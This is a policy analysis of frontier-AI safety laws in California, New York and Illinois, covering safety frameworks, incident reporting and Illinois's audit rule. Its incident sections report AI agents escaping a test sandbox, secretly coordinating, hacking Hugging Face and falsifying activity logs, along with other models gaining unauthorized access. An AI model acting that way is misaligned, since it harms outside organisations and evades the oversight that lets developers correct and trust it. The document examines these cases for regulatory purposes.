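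The order of the companies is probably more reliable than the exact grades. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, and the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't reproduce the averages. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of the seven experts founded Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. Still, xAI's framework scored barely above companies with no framework, which is a poor result under any weighting.

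xAI's result may matter legally too. Internal governance is one of SB 53's ten subjects, and the reviewers found that xAI's framework lacked provisions on it. If they are right, the attorney general wouldn't need to assess any technical evidence to bring a case, because a required part of the document would simply be missing.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) used a more transparent method. The researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and gave a supporting quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. The median company scored 18 percent.

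A low score partly reflects how young AI safety is as a field, because the criteria came from risk management in established industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, which have had decades of accidents to learn from. The researchers also found that companies fall short of what the AI industry has already shown to be achievable, which is harder to excuse. Many could improve a lot by copying the best parts of their competitors' frameworks.

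This assessment came out just before SB 53 took effect and could serve as a baseline, but the 2026 index uses a different scale, so comparing the two wouldn't show how much has changed since then. The Future of Life Institute does report that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. That suggests the laws have led to longer documents, and perhaps better ones, though it is hard to separate California's influence from Europe's.

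A more detailed framework is possible. In *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wrote one for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies. The draft has sections on monitoring models after release, using independent outside assessors, and giving the people responsible for risk enough resources. A company could adapt it for both the United States and the European Union, so the effort of writing a serious framework shouldn't be much of an obstacle.

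### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it was the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised not to release a model at that level without safeguards.

OpenAI classified the model this way as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that it reached the threshold, according to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. The company also added safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking.

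The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that the framework also called for safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's wishes by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

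OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and noted that it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Its tests had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its Safety Advisory Group had agreed.

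But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and said OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

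The critics seem to have the better reading, but a case against OpenAI could still fail. The Future of Life Institute summarized OpenAI's framework in November 2025, before anyone had a stake in this dispute. It listed security controls, safeguards against misuse and safeguards against misalignment as required at High, and mentioned no condition about autonomy. However, a short summary can leave out a condition, and OpenAI knows best what it meant.

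The good-faith exception would probably protect OpenAI's public statements that it had complied, provided that its reading of the framework was reasonable. A court would still have to decide what the ambiguous passage required to determine whether releasing the model broke the framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a similar rule for frameworks would give companies a reason to write them clearly. SB 53 has no such rule, although it requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

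If the clarification in OpenAI's system card materially changed the framework, the company had 30 days to publish the modified framework with a justification. It had no such duty if the clarification only explained what the framework already meant. A company that can describe a change as a clarification can therefore avoid justifying it.

The case also depends on GPT-5.3-Codex being above the compute threshold. OpenAI didn't dispute this in the reply that Nolan reported. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

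Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 sets such a low standard. A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding one clause about autonomy to its framework, without becoming any safer.

In July 2026 a more serious dispute followed the Hugging Face hack. According to Fortune (2026), Calvin and Johnston both argued that an internal model appeared to have reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. If it had, the framework required OpenAI to have suitable safeguards in place before continuing development.

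The hack fell outside SB 53's definitions of serious harm, but the duty to follow a framework could still apply, because a company can break its framework without causing any deaths or injuries. The promises in a company's framework may therefore cover dangerous events that the legislature left out, if those promises are clear enough to enforce.

### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of disclosure usually argue that nobody yet knows which safety rules are right. Methods for testing and containing models change every few months, and a legislature can easily take a year to amend a statute. Anthropic makes this argument when it calls for public visibility into safety practices without locking in particular technical approaches. The compute threshold is a good example of the danger of writing technical details into law, because some leading models already fall below it.

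But flexibility also lets companies lower their standards. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified. The law does make this hard to do quietly, but it does little to stop a company from doing it openly. The weaker pause commitments of 2026 suggest that companies will accept some criticism in exchange for more freedom.

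A law could avoid vague promises and still be flexible. It could require every company to state a measurable threshold for each major risk and a measurable standard for its safeguards, but let the company choose the numbers. Developers could update them as the science improved, and outsiders could at least see when a company had missed its own target. Companies already run tests that produce numbers for many risks, though others, such as a model deceiving its developer, would be hard to quantify.

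Another argument for disclosure is that it produces the evidence lawmakers need to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the dilemma this evidence is meant to ease. Governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. People involved in the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES, so it is close to the thinking of both the regulated companies and the regulator.

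The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint is fairly good evidence for this view. The Midas Project had no inside access, but it could compare what OpenAI had promised in one public document with what OpenAI reported in another, and it found a discrepancy that the company had to explain.

The evidence is less useful for comparing companies, because each one chooses its own thresholds and tests. A "High" rating at OpenAI, for example, has no exact equivalent at Google DeepMind. Redactions can also hide the details needed for a comparison. The Carnegie paper treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make, and it is probably the most important one for comparing companies.

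The main objection to disclosure laws is that they let companies set their own standards. A developer with a weak framework can follow it perfectly and still release a dangerous model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to check compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

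The yearly audit in Illinois answers the complaint about checking whether companies follow their frameworks. It won't make those frameworks stricter, because an auditor will have to report that a company complied even if the framework it followed is weak. New York's office could do more by insisting on detail, though a detailed framework can still be weak.

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that a stricter law could not have been enacted, as the veto of SB 1047 had shown. CSIS found that across the states, the strictest proposals failed and more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Supporters can also argue that a promise the state can enforce, even a weak one, is better than a stronger promise that a company can drop whenever it likes.

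This reply is less convincing now than it was in 2025, because lawmakers who were waiting for evidence have some. Ziosi and others note in their Carnegie report that once-hypothetical risks have become documented concerns, including models that found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but now wants more than disclosure. In June 2026, it proposed requiring frontier developers to test their models for a set list of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, and publish the findings (Anthropic, 2026). They would answer to a government agency with the authority to act on the results. A company could no longer comply with the law just by keeping its own promises.

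## Reports on new models, internal use and safety incidents

Safety frameworks describe what companies plan to do, and the three states rely on reports to learn what happens afterwards. Developers publish a report with each new frontier model, large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and every frontier developer must notify the state of critical safety incidents. The duty to report incidents had its first real test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

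### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Outsiders may therefore have no chance to object before the release, and no state official has to approve the report.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI laws, defines deployment as letting a third party use, modify or copy a model, or combine it with other software. Giving access mainly so that others can develop or evaluate the model doesn't count, so a company can send a model to outside testers without publishing anything.

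However, the definition has no minimum number of users. Anthropic's cyber policy manager, Kyla Guru, told a California hearing that the company previewed its Mythos model in April 2026 and released it to the public in June as Fable 5 (transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). In the first month of the preview, about 50 organizations used the model for practical work rather than evaluation, finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. If Mythos is above the compute threshold, Anthropic's duty to publish would have begun with the preview, not in June.

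Small developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments they made under their frameworks, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took to follow the frameworks.

Suppose a company finds that a new model comes close to its threshold for biological weapons. The company adds filters and lets an outside laboratory test them for a week. Its report would have to cover the assessment, the result, the filters and the laboratory's involvement. The report could omit how much access the laboratory had and whether the company restricted what the laboratory could publish.

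An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required those details. *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that companies would also have had to explain any decision to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk and acknowledge the limitations of the tests behind that decision. By September, legislators had simplified the disclosures. The committee listed this among the changes they made to satisfy the bill's opponents.

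A company can put all of the required information in its system card instead of writing a second document. But readers then have to find the legally required parts in a very long document, and the company doesn't have to label them.

New York's requirements are the same as California's. The Illinois General Assembly added a requirement that large developers provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, to make companies' claims about their models easier to verify. Researchers could then collect the summaries automatically but would still struggle to compare them, because the statute doesn't prescribe a common format and each company chooses its own tests.

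### Summaries of risk from internal use

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and may never release it at all. The company doesn't have to publish a transparency report during that time, although the model may already be dangerous. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an early version of Mythos broke out of an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, then went further and found a way to reach the wider internet. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on its unreleased Astra model in August 2026 until it had stronger security controls, because the model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

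All three laws require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are the only regular reports a state receives about models that a company hasn't released. The safety framework also covers internal use, but it describes only general procedures, and an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong.

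The summaries are due to Cal OES and its counterparts in New York and Illinois every three months, unless the company has a different schedule. In California, a company can choose any other reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing. New York's new AI office has to agree to the change, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). The Illinois agency's agreement is also required, but the wording doesn't make clear whether it has to agree to the schedule itself or only to later updates.

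How much a company must report depends heavily on how often it assesses its models. It must summarize "any assessment" it makes, but the reporting provisions don't specify when it must make one. A company that commits to monthly assessments in its framework will have plenty to report, while one that commits to them only before "extensive" internal use may have very little.

None of the statutes defines internal use either, so a company could argue that training or testing a model is different from using it. That reading would defeat much of the duty's purpose, but OpenAI evidently thought the law needed to be clearer or stronger here. On 22 August 2026, it asked California to extend SB 53's monitoring to models in training and evaluation (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*).

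The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made companies publish their internal-use assessments. The enacted law exempts summaries of these assessments from public records requests and requires Cal OES to limit access to staff who specifically need the information. There is a good argument for confidentiality, since an honest account of a weakness in an unreleased model could help attackers, and a company that expected its account to become public would probably write a blander one. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the summaries are useful or whether companies are sending them.

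California's SB 53 requires Cal OES to review incident reports, but not the summaries. It also expressly allows officials to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but doesn't mention sharing the summaries. New York's office can share both with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, so a worrying summary is more likely to reach someone who can act on it in New York.

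Jonathan Snow, deputy director of homeland security at Cal OES, told the hearing on 10 August 2026 that the summaries would help the state spot patterns of risk that attackers might exploit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the privacy committee, asked him whether the state's online portal had received any reports. Snow replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents, but did not directly answer the question. Bauer-Kahan had already said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

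### Which incidents companies must report

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. New York's wording came from California, because Governor Hochul opened negotiations on the RAISE Act with a proposal that nearly copied SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Illinois then used the same text. All three definitions therefore include the late changes that California's legislators made.

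| Type of incident | SB 53 draft of July 2025 | Enacted text in all three states |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | Always reportable | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
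| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Always, outside a test designed to elicit this | Outside such a test, and only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Under SB 53, a developer doesn't have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident until the theft has caused death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the full weights, it might have the model for a year before the developer had to report it. The law requires a developer's framework to cover the security of unreleased weights, so legislators clearly saw the danger, but the reporting duty does little to warn the state when that security fails.

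Deception is the only category that doesn't require actual harm, so it is the state's main chance of an early warning. Whether the state gets that warning depends largely on how officials interpret "materially increased".

The deadlines for reporting a safety incident differ more than the definitions do. California gives a company 15 days from discovering the incident. New York gives it 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so. Illinois also uses 72 hours and the reasonable-belief test. The enacted Illinois statute sets this deadline, and Davis Wright Tremaine and Morrison Foerster both report it, although the CSIS comparison lists 15 days.

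The deadlines can be further apart than the lengths of the reporting periods suggest, because those periods can start on different days. Suppose engineers find strong signs on 1 March that a model has been dangerously hiding its actions from a monitoring system, and an internal inquiry confirms this on 10 March. In New York and Illinois, the company probably has to report by about 4 March. In California, it could argue that it only discovered the incident on 10 March and has until 25 March.

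All three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The event must already count as a critical safety incident, so the rule is mostly useful when an incident has begun to cause harm and is still going on.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
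|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| What the yearly state report covers | Anonymized, combined information on incidents | The same, plus other relevant safety information and proposed changes to the law | The same as New York |

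A company's incident report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The company can amend the report when it learns more. A company operating nationally will have to report the same incident in several states. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the agencies only have to review reports from developers.

Nobody can obtain an incident report through a public records request in any of the three states. The information in these reports can become public mainly through the yearly reports to governors and legislatures. Those yearly reports may not reveal much, because there are so few frontier developers that even a short description of an unusual incident could identify the company.

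### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking and tested how well they could do it. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step human direction. According to KQED, OpenAI had told them to hack but not to leave the closed test environment. They got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they had worked out that it might hold the answers to the test.

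Pho reported in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were secretly communicating, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The research model was the main driver of the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

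Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack to its own testing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 21 July that the company had suffered a "significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, later told the California hearing that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

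OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. Snow told the hearing that the company had detected similar behavior in the weeks before the attack but hadn't fixed the problem in time. OpenAI's investigation found evidence that its training might have accidentally reinforced some of the behavior, Axios reported.

An internal-use summary at the end of June could in theory have alerted Cal OES to the odd event in testing. But SB 53 requires these summaries to cover only a company's risk assessments, so OpenAI could have left the event out unless its staff had already analyzed what it meant for catastrophic risk. The confidentiality rules make it hard for the public to find out whether OpenAI included it.

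The disclosure led other companies to look for similar cases. Anthropic checked about 141,000 of its test records and found three in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Guru told the hearing that Claude hadn't broken out of anything. An outside contractor had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, while Claude's instructions described it as offline. Meta has also disclosed incidents of unauthorized access.

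### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Snow told the hearing that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, and that what the state knew about these incidents came from voluntary disclosures. He was clearly right about the threshold for three of the four categories in the definition.

Nobody has reported any death or injury from the hack. That rules out the category for stolen or altered weights, whatever the agents had access to, and the category for loss of control, even though OpenAI did lose control of its agents. The July 2025 draft would probably have covered the hack, since financial loss or property damage would have been enough, and investigating and repairing a breach costs a company money.

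The incident falls outside the catastrophic risk category only because of the size of the harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control, and the definition lists both as ways a catastrophe could happen. But there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion.

Deception is much harder to rule out. According to Mission Local's account of a METR review, the agents left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. Falsifying logs looks much like a deceptive technique for subverting a developer's monitoring. This category doesn't require anyone to be hurt.

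The law's exception covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether the agents would falsify their logs, so a test in which they unexpectedly did so seems to fall outside the exception. KQED described the exception more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

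Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could point out that it had removed the usual safeguards for the test and that the agents were trying to get test answers, not to hurt anyone. Lindsay argued at the hearing that the conditions did not reflect how the company normally deploys its models. On the other side, hundreds of agents had cooperated to escape and attack a real company, and similar behavior aimed at a hospital or power network could kill many people. The statute also sets no baseline for measuring the increase in risk.

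The argument for requiring a report seems at least as strong as the one against. In their exchange about the threshold, Bauer-Kahan and Snow discussed deaths, injuries and the billion-dollar figure, but not deception. Snow testified before METR published its review in late August, so he may not have known about the falsified logs. In September, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local only that the law was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but doesn't explain why this incident didn't qualify.

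The compute threshold also limits the reporting duty. Guru acknowledged that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, so the duty didn't apply to it. She suggested that legislators consider whether the threshold should be lowered, now that less capable models were also doing dangerous things.

### The same incident in New York and Illinois

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force in July 2026, but the result would probably have been the same under them, because their definitions use the same four categories and conditions. OpenAI would have had to report the hack only if it counted as deception that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

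In that case the shorter deadline would have mattered. If OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on 18 July, its report would have been due by 21 July in New York and Illinois, and by 2 August in California. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so even under the 72-hour rule the states might not have found out much sooner than they did from the newspapers. A report on the irregular activity in May would have been far more valuable, since it could have come before the attack, but that activity too would have had to qualify as deception.

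New York's law is also limited to frontier models that are at least partly developed, deployed or operated in the state, according to the New York State Senate. This makes little difference for a public model, which New Yorkers can use. For a research model used only inside the company, OpenAI could argue that no development, deployment or operation took place in New York. The Illinois rules on incident reports have no such condition.

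One advantage of the New York and Illinois laws is that state agencies can include any information they consider relevant to frontier model safety in their yearly reports. They could therefore discuss an event like the Hugging Face hack even if no company had to report it. California's report, due from January 2027, covers only critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. If Cal OES keeps to its view, the first report could omit the Hugging Face hack, the best-known AI incident of the year.

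### Whether the threshold should change

Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, defended it soon after the hack. He told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong, and that he had worked with Newsom on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful" and that the governor would sign. By September he was emphasizing what California had lost with the veto of SB 1047. He told Mission Local that the older bill would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to become involved.

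He is probably right about some of these. SB 1047's ban on risky models would not have helped, because it allowed companies to keep training and evaluating them, and OpenAI was evaluating its models when they escaped. But by then the bill would have required a safety protocol, a shutdown capability and outside audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the state could by now have been working on mandatory audits and extra measures against loss of control. It is less certain that any of this would have prevented the hack.

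Newsom's office answered the criticism by pointing to SB 53, which a spokesperson described as "designed to be updated" as threats evolve. This defense is weak for the reporting threshold, because the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations deal only with which models and developers the law covers, not the definition of a critical safety incident. The yearly reports in New York and Illinois, by contrast, can recommend changes to any part of the law.

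A better defense of the narrow definition is that companies have disclosed serious incidents voluntarily. Bauer-Kahan, though a critic of the law, said the voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53. The public would have learned nothing from a short, confidential notice to Cal OES. OpenAI published a 37-page account in August, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis the same day, Fortune reported.

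But OpenAI also decided what the outside researchers could examine. They reviewed a period of no more than 18 days, ending on 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Calvin told Mission Local that this left open what OpenAI knew and when.

Voluntary disclosure also misses incidents that a company prefers not to discuss. Mission Local reports that in September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed case from May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Hugging Face also announced its breach before OpenAI admitted causing it. A mandatory report is most useful when the victim hasn't noticed the attack or doesn't know where it came from.

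Snow said that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. Ziosi and others wrote in a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment that California would need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state has also acted on the hack outside the reporting rules. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation, and California later sued.

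Legislators could restore the July 2025 wording, which would make any loss of control that causes damage to money or property reportable. The Hugging Face hack would have been reportable under that wording, but because it sets no minimum amount, it might also cover many trivial cases, such as an agent deleting a customer's files by mistake. A narrower option is to require a report whenever a developer's model gains unauthorized access to another organization's systems, regardless of the damage. That would cover the Anthropic cases as well, provided the rule also applied to models below the compute threshold.

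Amending the definition in California would not change it in New York or Illinois, which would each have to pass their own amendment.

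## The annual independent audit required in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to compare their frameworks, transparency reports and incident notices with what happened inside the company. Companies write these documents themselves, and in California and New York no outsider routinely makes that comparison. The audit requirement is in a single subsection of the act, and trade groups aimed much of their criticism of the bill at it.

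### Hiring the auditor

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. For example, a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, because the test uses the preceding year's revenue. The audit duty then applies to it from 1 April 2029.

The Illinois law as enacted requires the company to "annually retain" an auditor, but it sets no deadline for finishing the audit and doesn't specify which months the audit must cover. A company could therefore hire its first auditor in December 2028 and receive the report well into 2029. Starting in the first week wouldn't achieve much, because the framework requirement takes effect on the same day as the audit requirement and there would be almost no record of the company following it.

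The company chooses and pays the auditor. It doesn't need a state agency's approval, and the act creates no license or register of auditors. But a company can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it can't make the payment or its amount depend on the results.

The act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the audited company surely counts, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract with that company does. The act has no separate ban on auditors selling other services to a client.

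Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, if it has worked with such experts before.

### What the auditor can see

The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The act doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, and it doesn't expressly let the auditor interview employees or test a model. The auditor could ask to do both and mention any refusal when describing its methods in the report.

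This access closes some gaps in the disclosure rules. The independent auditor must check compliance with Illinois's redaction rules, which means comparing the redacted text with the reason given for removing it. The auditor can also check whether the company sent its confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and compare those summaries with the assessments behind them.

Companies can impose security protocols that forbid the auditor from taking notes or copying documents, require the auditor to read documents on company premises, and require confidentiality. Some of these restrictions are sensible, but an auditor who can't keep notes has to write and sign a detailed assessment largely from memory. If the attorney general later questioned a favorable conclusion, the auditor might have no evidence to support it.

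### The report and its readers

The auditor must state whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has put senior people in charge of compliance and given them enough power. The rest of the report covers who worked on the audit, what conflicts of interest they had, what information they reviewed, and how they reviewed it. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

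The company receives the report first and then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary, and to send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company apparently writes the summary, since the act doesn't assign that task to the auditor.

State officials have no general right to unredacted audit reports. They can request access, but the company's redactions still apply. The act nevertheless exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit.

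The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as "a frontier model" is deployed, plus five years. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean the life of "the model". That reading is hard to apply because the audit covers a company's conduct, not a single model. If the phrase means any of the company's frontier models, a company that always has one deployed must keep every report indefinitely.

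A favorable report doesn't protect the company from penalties, and the act doesn't require it to follow the auditor's recommendations. The audit also never delays a release, so a model could be on sale for most of a year before an auditor examines how the company approved it.

### How the clause changed in May 2026

The first version of the audit clause, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), specified almost nothing about the auditor. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the amendment on 11 May. Two days later, Senate Republican leader John Curran told a committee that he saw nothing to stop his "next-door neighbor" from being the auditor, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

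Edly-Allen filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) on 19 May. Its audit clause became law unchanged. Capitol News Illinois reported that the amendments reflected requests from the emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws. Curran became a co-sponsor on 27 May, according to LegiScan.

| | First version, 11 May | Enacted text |
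|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Independence | Only the word "independent" | No financial interest in either direction; no pay tied to results |
| Competence | No requirement | Demonstrated competence, including experience with frontier safety experts |
| Breaches to report | Any the auditor identifies | Material deviations |
| Security limits on the auditor | Not mentioned | Company may impose them |
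| State's access to the report | On request, with redactions only where federal law requires them | On request, with the company's own redactions |

The new version addresses Curran's complaint reasonably well. It also gives companies more control over what the auditor can take away and what the state can read, and it lets the auditor leave out minor breaches. The change to the state's access is the hardest to justify, because the agency already handles confidential incident reports and could have protected an audit report the same way.

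### Compliance, adequacy and safety

An audit of a frontier developer could answer any of three questions:

- **Compliance:** did the company do what its framework and the law required?
- **Adequacy:** would the framework keep the risk acceptably low if the company followed it?
- **Safety:** how dangerous is the model itself?

SB 315 requires a compliance audit. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes this as relatively modest, since the auditor doesn't evaluate a model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards.

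The compliance audit covers only "the requirements of this Section", meaning those on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, redactions and false statements. It leaves out the act's rules on incident reports and whistleblowers, which are in other sections. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the act's obligations in general, as do Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and several other law firms' summaries. Morrison Foerster limits it to the framework requirements, which is closer to the text but slightly too narrow.

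For example, if a company missed the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident to the state, the auditor wouldn't have to mention it unless the company's framework had promised to meet that deadline. But frameworks have to cover incident response, so if the framework were detailed, the audit would still cover much of the company's incident reporting.

If a company's framework is detailed, the audit can also cover some questions of adequacy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) includes the "actual effectiveness" of safeguards among the things companies must demonstrate in an AI audit. Under SB 315, a company must demonstrate this only if it has promised a particular level of effectiveness. An auditor can check a numerical promise about filters but has little to measure if the company promised only "appropriate" ones.

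The assessment of internal controls is probably the part of the audit that goes furthest beyond compliance. Latham & Watkins suggest that auditors will look at whether the people in charge of safety have enough authority and resources, and cite a chief AI safety officer and board oversight as possible controls. A good auditor would point out if a company's safety officer had no power to delay a launch, even if nobody had broken a rule.

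### How a weak framework passes

Suppose a company tests its models by having them attack 20 simulated corporate networks. Its framework requires extra safeguards only if a model breaks into more than half of them without human help. A new model breaks into nine. A vice president reviews the result and signs the approval. The company then releases the model without extra safeguards and publishes a summary of the test in its transparency report.

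That autumn, the auditor confirms from the logs that the company ran the test before release. The vice president's signature is on file, and the published summary matches the internal results. The framework covers all ten subjects the statute lists, and the company has sent the state its summaries of internal use. The auditor correctly concludes that the company substantially complied.

But the threshold is far too high. The model broke into 45 percent of the networks. If real networks are similar and each attack succeeds or fails independently, someone who used the model to attack three companies would have about an 83 percent chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.55³ ≈ 0.83). An auditor judging adequacy would have objected to the threshold, while one judging safety would also have tested the model, perhaps with better hacking tools, and might have found that it could break into 14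 networks.

Suppose a competitor sets its threshold at two networks and promises that two outside laboratories will test its safeguards before release, but releases the model before one of them has finished. Its model is much better protected than the first company's, but its auditor will probably have to report a material deviation. Anyone who compared only the published summaries would therefore trust the company with the weaker safeguards.

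The first company's audit still has some value. Critics can read the threshold in the company's published framework, and the audit gives them good reason to believe the company ran the test the framework describes. They can then argue about the threshold itself.

### False reassurance

Amy Bos of the trade association NetChoice told an Illinois House committee that the audit would become "theater". She argued that auditors can't check compliance with undefined terms (Bos, 2026, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Some of her main examples don't apply to the enacted law, which doesn't ban "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and has no rules on child safety.

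Her argument is stronger against the companies' own wording. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites a typical commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input", as too vague to audit. A company can meet that commitment without consulting anyone.

The center wants companies to write more concrete frameworks, but the audit gives them another reason to stay vague, because vague wording will make a favorable report easier to get.

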